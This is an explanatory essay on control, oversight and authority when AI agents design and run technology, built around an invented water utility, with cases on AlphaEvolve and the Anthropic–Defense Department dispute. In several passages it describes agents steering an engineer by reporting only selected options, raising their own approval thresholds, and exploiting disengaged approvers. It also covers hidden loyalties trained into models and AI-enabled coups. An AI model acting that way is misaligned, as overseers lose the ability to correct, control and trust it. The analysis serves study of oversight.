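# Control and oversight when AI systems design and operate technologies autonomously

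## What it means for AI to design, change and run technology

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to take many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. The model is usually a large language model, which is trained on text and can write computer code. The tools are programs that let the model read a file, search the web, move money or change a machine's settings. Companies now use agents to write software, install it and keep it running, and to improve the chips and data centres that AI models depend on.

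Since at least the 1970s, researchers have studied how people supervise automatic machinery. Most of that work assumes that people designed the machinery. When AI agents also design it and keep revising it while it is in use, it becomes harder to say who controls the technology, who could stop it, and who is responsible for the damage if it fails.

### Designing, modifying and operating

Designing a system means choosing its parts and the rules they follow. Modifying it means changing those parts or rules after the system has gone into service. Operating it means choosing actions from moment to moment under the current rules. Many automatic systems do only one of these. An autopilot operates an aircraft it did not help design, and a program that drafts circuit layouts does not operate the finished chip.

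Mistakes in designing, changing and operating a technology show up in different ways. A bad operating decision, such as running a pump too fast, usually shows on a gauge within minutes. A design flaw can stay hidden for years, until conditions arise that the designer overlooked. Changes tend to go wrong where new parts interact with old ones, even when the new parts have passed their own tests and the old ones have worked for a decade.

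An invented water utility illustrates what changes when AI agents do all of this work. The utility supplies 300,000 people in a hilly city from 60 pumping stations. Water pressure must be high enough for top floors and fire hydrants but low enough not to burst the older mains. The managers have given the agents the goal of keeping the pressure at every customer's connection between 2 and 6 bar while spending as little as possible on electricity. The agents write the software that sets pump pressures, install it on the station computers, revise it as demand and power prices shift, and run it. They install about forty revisions on an ordinary day. The one engineer on duty has a screen of pressures and alarms, an approve button for revisions that the software marks as major, and a stop switch that puts every pump on a fixed speed. The managers and a board are above her, and a public regulator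 and the AI company that supplies the model are outside the utility.

Before the agents were introduced, each station had a fixed automatic controller that followed a rule such as "below 3 bar, speed the pump up; above 5 bar, slow it down". A person wrote the rule, a colleague could read it, and it did not change from day to day, so what the engineer learned about it remained true. With the agents, a month of good behaviour is evidence about earlier versions of software that has since been revised more than a thousand times.

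Even before AI systems began changing it, staff at utilities seldom understood their software. They bought it from a vendor and installed updates that nobody on site had read, so AI revisions differ only in degree in how much of the code goes unread. But a vendor's update arrives a few times a year, and somebody at the vendor chose the new rule and can be asked why. The engineer who receives forty revisions a day has less time for each, and there may be nobody who chose the rule and can explain it.

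### Control, oversight, authority and accountability

Control is the ability to make outcomes follow one's goals. Oversight means watching a system, judging what it does and being able to stop or correct it. Authority, in its formal sense, is the recognised right to make a decision, with or without real influence over what gets decided. Accountability is the duty to explain an outcome and bear consequences for it. People often blur these terms in everyday speech because in a small workshop one person has all four, but at the utility they are divided among different parties.

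Suppose the agents submit a revision that changes how twelve stations share the load. Under the utility's rules, only the engineer may approve or refuse it, but she cannot follow the code. Either decision would be a guess, so she has authority but hardly any control. A contractor who left last year and still has a working password has control without authority, because he can set any pressure he likes but has no right to do so.

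Control can also exist without oversight. A spring-loaded valve that opens at 7 bar caps the pressure in a main while nobody watches it. An overseer may also lack control in the full sense. The engineer can see pressure falling near the hospital, judge that the agents are at fault and stop them, but the fixed pump speeds may not bring the pressure back. If the main bursts, the chief executive will have to account for it to the regulator, although nobody in the building could have prevented it. The AI company may have a contractual right to replace the model but no duty to explain the results to anyone in the city.

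Three related terms describe how far a person oversees a machine's actions. A person *in the loop* must approve each action before it happens. A person *on the loop* watches and may intervene. A person *out of the loop* does neither, or learns of the action too late to affect it. The engineer is in the loop for major revisions, on the loop while the pumps are running, and out of the loop for minor revisions, which take effect without her. It would be true that the utility "has a human in the loop", but the regulator would learn very little from that alone.

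### What control requires

Control requires a goal, observation of what is happening, a model of how actions lead to outcomes, and action that takes effect in time. Any of these can be missing even when the others work well.

Stating a goal well enough for a machine to pursue it takes more work than it may seem. The goal "between 2 and 6 bar at the lowest cost" doesn't limit how fast the pressure may change, and sudden changes crack pipes. Agents could therefore meet the target every minute and still wreck the network. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that specialists using AlphaEvolve, Google's agent for improving computer programs, got valid solutions only after they had spent many months discovering constraints they hadn't known they needed to state.

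What the engineer at the utility can observe depends on where the sensors are and what the software displays. Her model, meaning her understanding of the network and its software, becomes slightly more out of date with each revision. She may also be unable to act in time, because a main can burst while she is opening the revision log.

In the 1950s, W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, proved a limit on all controllers. Under his law of requisite variety, a controller needs enough different responses to match the different disturbances it has to counter. Suppose there are D possible disturbances and R possible responses, and any single response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance. Then even the best choice of responses leaves at least D/R different outcomes. This is because each response can produce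 a given outcome for only one disturbance, so R responses can produce that outcome for at most R disturbances, and covering all D takes at least D/R outcomes. With twelve kinds of fault and three responses (approve, refuse, stop), the engineer cannot hold the network to fewer than four outcomes.

That argument depends on the condition in the middle of it, which a good stop switch breaks by turning many different faults into one known state. A crude switch can therefore be more useful than a large panel of controls, but only where the known state is safe. A city, for example, still needs water while its pumps run at fixed speed. Having enough responses also does not help an engineer who cannot tell which one to use.

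### Scales of delegation

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and set out the best-known scale for dividing work between people and computers. The scale has ten levels of automation. Applied to one pump setting, the levels are as follows.

| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
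| 1 | The engineer works out the setting and hands it to the computer to carry out |
| 2 | The computer lists possible settings |
| 3 | The computer lists settings and recommends one, which she may ignore |
| 4 | The computer selects a setting, and she decides whether to apply it |
| 5 | The computer selects a setting and applies it if she approves |
| 6 | The computer selects a setting and tells her in time for her to stop it |
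| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always tells her afterwards |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and tells her only if she asks |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and tells her only if it judges that she should know |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell her |

At level 5 of Sheridan's scale, a person is "in the loop" and must approve an action before the system takes it, while at level 6 she is "on the loop" and has a limited time to veto it. From level 7 upwards, the levels differ mostly in what she is told afterwards, so the scale measures both who acts and who is informed. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

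A single number also doesn't show which parts of the work are automated, since a computer may do all of the measuring and none of the deciding. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. Each function can have its own level of automation. The utility might automate its sensors fully, let software forecast the morning's demand, leave the choice of pressure to the engineer and use motors to turn the valves. Parasuraman and colleagues also argued that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. For example, an engineer who no longer chooses the pressure has to monitor the system that does.

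A more recent scale starts from the person's role. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, the user being whoever makes the initial request, whether a person or another AI agent. It has five levels:

- As an *operator*, the user plans the work and calls on the agent for help.
- As a *collaborator*, she shares planning and execution with the agent, and can take over its part at any time.
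- As a *consultant*, she gives directions and preferences but may have no means of taking over directly.
- As an *approver*, she hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants a consequential action signed off.
- As an *observer*, she can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other means of control.

The essay's main argument is that developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has, however capable it is. They can make a highly capable agent ask before every step, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple task. The essay also describes a risk in relying on user approval. A disengaged user may approve requests without checking them, and an agent whose aims differ from hers could exploit that to get risky actions approved.

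### When the AI also writes the rules

These scales describe how a person and a machine share a task whose terms someone else has set. A computer in 1978 might help an operator turn a nut on the seabed, but it did not redesign the operator's control panel. The utility's agents do something close to that, because their software determines what appears on the engineer's screen and which revisions count as major and therefore go to her for approval. If a revision raises the threshold for "major", the engineer moves from level 5 to level 7 or 8 for a whole class of changes, without anyone having decided that she should.

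*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* comes closest to addressing this difficulty. It illustrates its levels with one example agent whose model, tools and surroundings stay fixed. It also proposes certificates in which an outside body caps the level of autonomy for an agent with a given specification in a given environment. A change to either can invalidate the certificate, which the developer must then renew, though minor updates could go through a quicker procedure. This is sensible for a product with occasional releases. At the utility, where agents may write themselves a new tool within a morning, the certifier would have to renew certificates throughout the day or approve a range of designs that do not exist yet.

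Defenders of the scales can reasonably reply that designing is a task like any other and can be rated separately. The engineer might be an approver for new designs and an observer for daily running. An accurate description of the utility needs at least these two ratings, but they are not independent, because whoever controls the design can change the rating for operation. The right to alter the approval rules, the screen and the stop switch therefore matters more than any other permission at the utility. If the utility wants its division of work to last, it has to keep all three where the agents cannot change them, for instance by giving the stop switch its own wires to the pump motors.

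### AlphaEvolve at Google

Google, for example, kept such limits in place when it used AlphaEvolve. A user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that can be changed, and writes an evaluator, a script that tests and scores each new version. Language models propose changes, the evaluator scores them, and the models build on the more promising versions in the next round.

One early use was in Google's data centres, where a system called Borg assigns computing jobs to machines. A machine that has run out of memory but still has idle processors can take no more work, and its processors are stranded. The white paper *AlphaEvolve* prints the rule that the agent found for ranking machines. Let *c* be the processing power a job needs divided by what the machine has free, and *m* the same ratio for memory. Then

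score = −(*c* + *m* + *c*/*m* + *m*/*c*)

and Borg favours the machine with the highest score. The last two terms are smallest when *c* equals *m*, so the rule rewards a balanced fit. Take a job that needs 4 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 8 cores and 16 gigabytes free scores −3. One with 5 cores and 32 gigabytes free scores about −4.6, and rightly so, since the job would leave it with a single core and 24 gigabytes that few other jobs could use.

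Google's engineers tested the rule in a simulator, on recent workloads that the agent had not seen, and then installed it across the whole fleet. It recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, and had been in production for over a year when Google DeepMind publicly announced the agent in *AlphaEvolve* (2025). The rule only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run a job, so a bad rule could have wasted capacity but could not have sent a job to a machine unable to run it. Google preferred this short piece of code to deep reinforcement learning partly because engineers could read it, predict its behaviour and repair it. AlphaEvolve redesigned only this rule, while Borg continued to assign jobs to machines and people decided what to install.

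AlphaEvolve's chip work began with a small change to an arithmetic circuit for Google's AI chips, known as TPUs, which removed some unnecessary bits. The chip's designers checked the change, and software used later in the design process independently found the same saving. A year later, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the agent had become a regular tool in TPU design, and Google had built into its next chips a circuit that its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, called "so counterintuitive yet efficient". In two days the agent found better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months. It also cut by 20% the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage for each request. Other changes cut 1% from the training time of Google's Gemini models, which AlphaEvolve itself runs on.

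In July 2026 Google put the system on general sale. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) collect customer reports in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*. At the payments company Klarna, the agent went through nearly 6,000 candidate programs in three weeks and doubled the speed of a large training pipeline. That is almost 300 a day, so the evaluator must have done nearly all of the rejecting. According to an engineering director at JetBrains, which makes tools for programmers, engineers there still own the benchmark, the review and the decision to release, whereas the water utility has largely given up all three.

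### How often agents act

It is hard to measure how many agents change things directly, as the utility's do, but *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) suggests a rapid shift in that direction. "Action" tools, which edit files, send emails or otherwise alter something outside the agent, rose from 27% to 65% of agent tool use between November 2024 and February 2026. The study covered 177,436 publicly available tools built on the Model Context Protocol, the main open standard for connecting agents to software. An AI model classified each tool as being for perception, reasoning or action, and human checkers agreed with it 81% of the time.

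The percentages are shares of downloads. Action tools made up only 36% of the tools that developers had published, but people downloaded them far more than other tools. Stein had download figures for about a fifth of the servers, the packages in which tools come, and counted each installation as one use of every tool inside. An installation may lead to thousands of actions or to none. The data are also weighted heavily towards programmers, since software and IT packages made up 90% of downloads, and they exclude companies' private tools. So the study is good evidence that developers increasingly equip agents to act, especially through general tools that control a browser or a whole computer. It cannot show that 65% of what agents do is action, or that they act unsupervised. In a survey that Stein cites, 68% of those deploying agents said their agents typically took ten steps or fewer before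 a person stepped in.

Stein also found that the share of new tool packages showing signs of AI help rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. The true share is probably higher, because the method detects only labelled traces of AI coding. Agents are helping to build the tools that other agents use. Stein warns that this kind of monitoring will stop working if agents start making their own tools as they need them, because those tools would never appear in a public registry.

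## How control passes to the AI and to the people behind it

The engineer at the water utility could keep her right to approve or refuse major revisions for years, yet stop deciding any of them. This would happen if she knew less about each revision than the agents that wrote it. Economists described the same process between bosses and subordinates long before AI agents existed.

### Formal and real authority

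The right that the engineer keeps is formal authority. Real authority is effective influence over the outcome, whoever holds the right. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents a mathematical model of how one party can hold formal authority while another has real authority. One of its examples is a company in which shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate it, and those executives often sign whatever the divisions propose. Each level could overrule the one below but lacks the knowledge to do it well.

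In the model, a boss, whom economists call the principal, and a subordinate can carry out one of at least three projects, or none. The projects look alike until someone investigates, and at least one is so bad that doing nothing is better than picking blindly. The principal investigates and has probability *E* of learning which project suits her best. The subordinate has probability *e* of learning which suits him best. If she is informed, she chooses her favourite. If only he is informed, he proposes his favourite and she accepts it, because his choice is usually worth something to her and a blind pick is not. If neither is informed, they carry out no project.

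The subordinate therefore decides whenever he is informed and she is not, which has probability (1 − *E*)*e*. Let her own favourite be worth 1 to her and his favourite be worth α on average. Before she subtracts the cost of investigating, her expected payoff is

*E* + (1 − *E*)*e*α

At the utility, the engineer is the principal and the AI agents are her subordinates. Suppose she has time to study most revisions in the first month but few a year later, when the agents have become much better informed.

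| | First month | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that she is informed (*E*) | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Chance that the agents are informed (*e*) | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| She decides | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| The agents decide | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| Nothing happens | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Her payoff if α = 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.884 |
| Her payoff if α = 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.58 |

If the agents' choices suit the engineer well (α = 0.9), their share of the decisions rises from 10% to 76% and her payoff falls by less than 1%, partly because they leave fewer problems unsolved. A manager who looked only at results would see no loss, and the engineer also saves the hours she used to spend investigating, so on these numbers she was right to hand over the decisions. If α is 0.5, the same shift reduces her payoff by almost a third.

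The model also explains why she gives up control. Becoming informed is worth 1 − α*e* to her, the difference between the value of her favourite option and the value she can expect if she leaves the choice to the agents. With α at 0.9, that gain drops from 0.55 to about 0.15 as the agents improve, so a busy person will sensibly check less. With α at 0.5, the gain would still be over 0.5 a year later, and she ought to keep checking. Her decision therefore depends on α, which she can learn mainly by investigating, and she has mostly stopped doing that.

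Counting refusals in the approval log would not reveal the problem, because engineers with very different payoffs can refuse equally often. In the simplest version of the model, only two projects are worth considering, and α is the chance that the engineer and the agents favour the same one. She refuses a proposal when both sides are informed and their favourites differ. This happens with probability *Ee*(1 − α), where *E* is the chance that she is informed and *e* is the chance that the agents are. With *e* at 0.95, an engineer who understands 80% of the revisions, and whose agents share her favourite 90% of the time, refuses 7.6% of the time. So does an engineer who understands only 20% and whose agents share her favourite 60% of the time, but her payoff is 0.66, compared with 0.97 for the first.

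Aghion and Tirole list several circumstances that move real authority downwards while the rules stay the same. A boss with many subordinates has less time for each. Urgency has a similar effect. Directors who wait for the documents before getting involved, for example, usually have to sign the annual report as it stands. Real authority also moves down when several superiors must all agree before any of them can intervene. If the utility required both the engineer and a duty manager to agree before stopping the pumps, the rule would give the agents more freedom, even if the utility meant it as a safeguard. Gans, in slides for the Technology Policy Institute's *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), applied the point about workload to machines. As a person monitors more environments, human oversight gives way at some point to what he called "real machine authority".

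All this is theory, supported only by casual evidence from business, and it fits AI agents imperfectly. Looser supervision makes a human subordinate work harder on his proposals because he expects them to stand, and in the model this is one of the main reasons to delegate. An AI agent doesn't slacken because someone may overrule it, so this reason largely disappears, and the saving in the boss's time has to justify the delegation alone.

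The person working beside the AI may put in less effort, though. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an employer who can give a decision either to a worker or to an AI system. The AI's choices match the employer's wishes more closely than the worker's do, but the worker won't learn about the options if her findings can't affect the outcome. An account from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) compares this to falling asleep at the wheel. In the model, an employer who needs the worker's effort does better to give her the decision, to spend less on making the AI reliable, and even to adopt an AI that may be biased. A worker who expects to dislike the AI's choice has a reason to look for a better one, which she wouldn't have if the AI were flawless.

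For the utility, buying a more accurate model can therefore reduce what the engineer knows, and so lower *E*, even if no one gives her more work. This does not mean the utility should buy a less accurate one. A deliberately unreliable system's errors would reach water customers, and the managers could give the engineer a reason to investigate in less harmful ways, such as by having her choose the pressure plan herself on some days.

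### Drafting the options

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate can steer a well-meaning boss without lying to her, by choosing which of his findings to report. Suppose twelve pumping stations are losing pressure, and leaving them alone is worth 3 out of 10 to the engineer. AI agents have found three repairs, worth 9, 6 and 4 to her. The repair worth 4 uses the least electricity, which the managers told the agents to save. If the agents propose only that repair, she approves it because 4 is better than 3. She would have chosen the repair worth 9 if she had seen all three.

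She was free to refuse in both cases, but refusing protected her only from proposals worse than doing nothing. When doing nothing is very bad, as in an emergency, she will accept almost any proposal.

Aghion and Tirole mention a partial remedy. A boss who knows that one of the possible projects would do real harm can withhold her signature until the subordinate proves that he is proposing a different one. The proof must be what they call hard information, which the boss can verify immediately and without effort or expense. Soft information is a suggestion that she can only accept or reject. At the utility, a pressure test that the engineer can rerun is close to hard information, while the agents' summary of their own revision is soft.

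Whether a subordinate volunteers background information depends on his interests. In the model, a better-informed boss more often chooses her own favourite option over her subordinate's, so he gains from informing her only if her favourite is worth more to him than the chance he already has of getting his own way. A subordinate who is almost always informed has a high chance of getting his way, so he keeps quiet. AI agents would face a similar incentive if their developer trained them to get revisions approved. The developer could also reward them for disclosing everything relevant, which no employer can do as directly with a person.

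For minor revisions, which need no approval, the engineer can only reverse what the agents have already done. Aghion and Tirole call this contingent delegation, in which the subordinate goes ahead and the boss steps in only if the damage exceeds the harm caused by stepping in. If throwing the stop switch means an hour of weak pressure across the city, she will tolerate every flaw that does less harm than that. Intervening tends to become more harmful over time, partly because staff lose the skill of running the pumps by hand.

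### Who stands behind the agents

Aghion and Tirole use α for how well a subordinate's choices match the boss's. They treat it as fixed, but add that a boss might raise it through recruitment, training and contractual rules. With AI agents, the company that builds the model does most of the training. So when the engineer stops making the decisions, much of her influence passes to people who have never seen the utility. If that company trained its agents to favour its own database, thousands of customers might end up using it even though no engineer had compared it with the alternatives.

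Other parties also gain or lose. The owners of the data centre where the model runs can cut off the service, even if they have no say in how the agents behave. The utility's managers, who deploy the agents and set the agents' goals, can now carry out a decision without persuading sixty station crews, but they come to depend on a supplier they can't easily replace. The engineer, as operator, keeps her responsibilities but loses knowledge. The state can order any of the others to do something, provided it can tell whether they have complied.

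When agents operate the valves, the station crews lose their informal power to refuse orders, and that power passes to whoever decides what the model will refuse. If a manager told the crews to cut the water to a neighbourhood that was withholding its rates, some would object, one might call a newspaper, and the order would probably fail. The same instruction to the agents would reach every valve unless the model refused or someone had built a block.

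### Anthropic and the US Defense Department

A dispute that began in autumn 2025 was about that power to refuse. Anthropic makes the Claude models, which US defence and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. Its terms for the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Department asked to use Claude for all lawful purposes. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Anthropic said that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that lawmakers had not written surveillance law with AI in mind.

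On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, a category that Congress created for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He barred military contractors from doing business with it but required it to keep serving his department for up to six months.

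The court's findings show that this veto had little force in practice. The limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. It could not see what the Department typed into Claude, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the Department had it. A deployed model stayed fixed until the Department had tested and approved a replacement. The Department therefore had real authority over all uses, including the two kinds over which Anthropic had a right on paper.

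The Department's stronger argument concerned how the model came to behave as it does. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote its risk memo, warned of a "black box" with possible hidden biases or backdoors, which nobody outside the developer can fully rule out. At a hearing in another court, Judge Neomi Rao also called the technology "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). But the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other such model, so changing suppliers would leave the Department just as exposed to this risk.

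Michael also said that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the Department to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to a limit. A company that took such calls would be taking part in military operations, whatever the contract said about who commands. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role beyond its usage terms. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) still thought the judge had given too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That concern is reasonable even if the punishment was not, and the Department could have addressed it by buying from another supplier, as the court said it was free to do.

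The courts have so far disagreed. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and set the designation aside. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a different statute. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority held that weighing the risks of new technology was part of the defence secretary's job. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the statute as covering suppliers that might sabotage or manipulate a product and saying its history concerned hostile states, not a contractor openly enforcing its terms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on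 13 October, and the request was still pending in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, since it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Outside the courts, the Department has largely got what it wanted. By September it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, according to Constantin. In June a presidential memorandum directed agencies to ensure that nobody can "disable, degrade, or modify" an AI system the military depends on without prior approval, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes a government that cannot build the leading models itself and uses contracts to gain leverage over the firms that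 can. The government's strongest leverage was that it had other suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that those suppliers had never raised such concerns.

### Losing influence without a takeover

The organisations in the Anthropic dispute each knew what they wanted. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues in six steps that people could lose control without anyone intending it.

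1. Economies, states and cultures serve people's interests partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on.
2. AI systems will become able to do most of this work better or more cheaply.
3. Competition will push companies and governments to use them, including those that would prefer not to.
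4. As institutions need people less, they come under less pressure to serve them, and votes, strikes and purchases lose some of their force.
5. Losses in one area speed up losses in the others. Wealth produced without workers can buy political influence, for example, and changed laws can then protect that wealth.
6. Past some point people would no longer have the means to reverse the process.

The essay concludes that humanity could permanently lose its influence over its own future even if no AI system is openly hostile and no single breakthrough occurs. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classes gradual loss of control as unintentional, with many contributing parties and no single defining event. In the pathway it describes, AI displaces people from paid work until they cannot afford basic needs. Because many parties contribute,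 it is hard to attribute the danger to any one of them. The utility's managers would be acting sensibly when they replaced the station crews, and so would the city's bus company and tax office when they replaced their own workers. Together, they would have removed most of the people who could have halted the city by striking.

The essay's argument depends mostly on its first step. Political scientists have long argued that governments funded by oil revenue answer less to their citizens because they don't need their taxes. Norway, the usual counterexample, had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and kept them afterward. Wealthy countries also look after retired people, even though they no longer work. A defender of the essay can reply that retired people vote, and that the officials, nurses and police officers who carry out what they vote for are citizens themselves. It is an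 open question whether voting would still protect people after AI had replaced those employees too, since no country has tried it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual accounts of this kind for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. The criticism matters because displaced workers can vote and may react long before step six. Mass unemployment could bring down a government, or lead to taxes and bans that slow the adoption of AI. The essay's own recommendations, including regulation and international coordination, presuppose that people will still be able to respond politically for some time. Its argument is best read as a warning about what happens if they wait, though it gives no date by which they must act.

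### Seizing power with fewer people

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) consider people who deliberately set out to take power. They start from the premise that nobody has ever seized or held a country alone. A coup needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to keep offices running and technicians to keep broadcasts on air, and any of them may refuse. In Moscow in August 1991, the plotters against Mikhail Gorbachev had tanks in the streets, but the units they relied on did not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

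The next premise is that sufficiently capable AI systems could do the work of all these people, and would do it for whoever controlled them. Davidson and his co-authors see three ways for a small group to gain that control. A head of government could openly replace staff with AI systems built to obey him. Someone at a developer could train a hidden loyalty into a model, which might then pass it on to the models it helps to build. Or a few people inside a company or government could have sole use of much stronger systems than anyone else has, particularly once AI does most AI research. The last premise is that laws and audits written for human staff will not stop such a group in time. If these premises hold, a handful of people could take over even a well-established democracy.

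The argument depends less on general trends than *Gradual Disempowerment* does, and its parts are easier to test separately. Auditors can search a model for hidden loyalties, though finding none would not prove that none exist. A legislature can find out who has access to the strongest systems. The premise that AI could replace the necessary soldiers and technicians is the hardest to judge in advance, because a coup has to succeed in streets and buildings as well as on computers, and a single overlooked group, such as the crew of a power station, could stop it.

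One safeguard is to build AI systems that refuse unlawful orders, as a conscientious soldier would, though the Anthropic dispute shows why this is difficult. Soldiers decide separately, so a plotter can't know beforehand how many will obey, whereas copies of one model will tend to decide alike, and largely as their developer trained them to. If the developer decides what the model refuses, an unelected company holds a veto over the state, which was Hegseth's complaint. But if the government can remove the refusals, they will not restrain the government. Davidson and his co-authors propose that developers and governments agree on rules against such uses and that several parties check compliance. This would partly restore the protection that came from needing many people's cooperation, provided that the checkers do not all answer to the same person. For now, people inside rival companies can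 still object in public, as employees of OpenAI and Google did when they filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities.

### Reasons to expect control to stay spread out

People have long delegated work they don't understand, so the shift of real authority is older than AI. Programmers rely on compilers to translate their code into instructions for a processor, and few of them read the result. Cities hire contractors to build bridges that no councillor could design. Aghion and Tirole's model of this shift doesn't include machines.

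A compiler follows a published definition of the programming language. It makes few choices that matter to its users, and so many people use the same one that they tend to find its mistakes. A contractor does make such choices, but his employees may talk or refuse to go along, and a court can make him pay damages. An AI agent chooses as freely as a contractor but has no employees who might talk. Even compilers deserve less trust than they get. In 1984 Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a compiler that could insert a secret way into a program and copy the same trick into later versions of itself, leaving no trace in the code that people read. People who worry about hidden loyalties in AI models fear much the same thing.

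Competition is a stronger reason for optimism. A utility that dislikes one model can buy another. It can also run a model with openly published weights (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour) on its own machines, where the developer can't withdraw it. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two models, and developers in India lost access to them overnight, according to Constantin. A local copy of an open model would have kept working.

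An open model still reflects how its developer trained it, and running it for millions of users takes computing power that few organisations own. Competition protects only some kinds of control. It makes a monopoly harder to hold, which weakens the case for expecting a coup by an AI developer. But it also drives the third step of *Gradual Disempowerment*, because a company that keeps people in charge of slow decisions may lose business to one that doesn't. In the Anthropic dispute, competition between suppliers shifted power from a developer to one of its customers, the US government.

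Finally, the owners keep their legal rights. Shareholders can still replace the board, the city can cancel the utility's AI contract, and voters can remove the mayor. Aghion and Tirole's model gives some support to the idea that owners keep control, since the principal can always overrule the subordinate and chooses how much to investigate. If the engineer became suspicious, she could go back to studying 80% of the major revisions, and she would again make most of the decisions.

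How well this works depends on how hard it is for her to become informed again. A city can recover its authority within months if it has kept its pump drawings, two or three people who can read them, and a contract that lets it leave the supplier. A city that has lost all of these still has the right to cancel, but its council would have to weigh every objection to the agents against the risk of leaving 300,000 people without water. The rights also do little for people who own nothing. If income came mainly from AI systems and data centres, legal title would protect the people who held shares in them, and everyone else would depend on the government being willing to tax and redistribute the proceeds.

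## How many decisions a person can supervise, and how fast

To regain authority over a system, an engineer has to understand each revision before it does damage. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who gave cybernetics its name, doubted that people could always do this. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued that a fast machine may finish its task long before people understand it, even if they may be able to understand any machine they build eventually. They may then be too late to prevent the damage, even if they have a working way to stop the machine.

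Wiener compared this to ataxia, in which a patient can't stand up because his muscles, though sound, no longer signal their position. Someone with a working off-switch can be just as helpless if she doesn't know when to press it. This can happen even with slow machinery, if information reaches the operator more slowly still. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns about the unsold bottles six months after he should have stopped production.

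Wiener's main example of a machine escaping its maker's control was a checkers program that learned to beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. Arthur Samuel, who had written such a program at IBM, replied to Wiener in *Science* four months later. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie", that it has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's or follow from them (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*).

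Samuel's reply is about where a machine's goals come from, but Wiener's argument about timing doesn't depend on that. A car has no will, yet its driver can still react too late. In comments on an earlier Wiener paper, Samuel (1981) still called these fears "largely unjustified", and two decades of mostly useful computing supported him. Yet in the same comments he credited the computer with a million-fold speed advantage over the brain, and Wiener's argument rests on that advantage.

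### The time available to intervene

A person can prevent a harm only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time to harm

The time to harm runs from the start of a fault to the point where nobody can prevent or undo the damage. Suppose a faulty revision at the water utility sets off an alarm after one minute, the engineer needs ten minutes to work out which revision caused it, and stopping the pumps takes her another minute. Those twelve minutes are soon enough if the fault is draining a reservoir over six hours. If the fault will crack a main in 40 seconds, the damage is done before the alarm sounds, and better training for the engineer would not prevent it.

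On 6 May 2010, the day of the Flash Crash, an American fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its algorithm set the selling rate at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders passed the contracts back and forth, which raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster. The price fell more than 5% in about four and a half minutes. Software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

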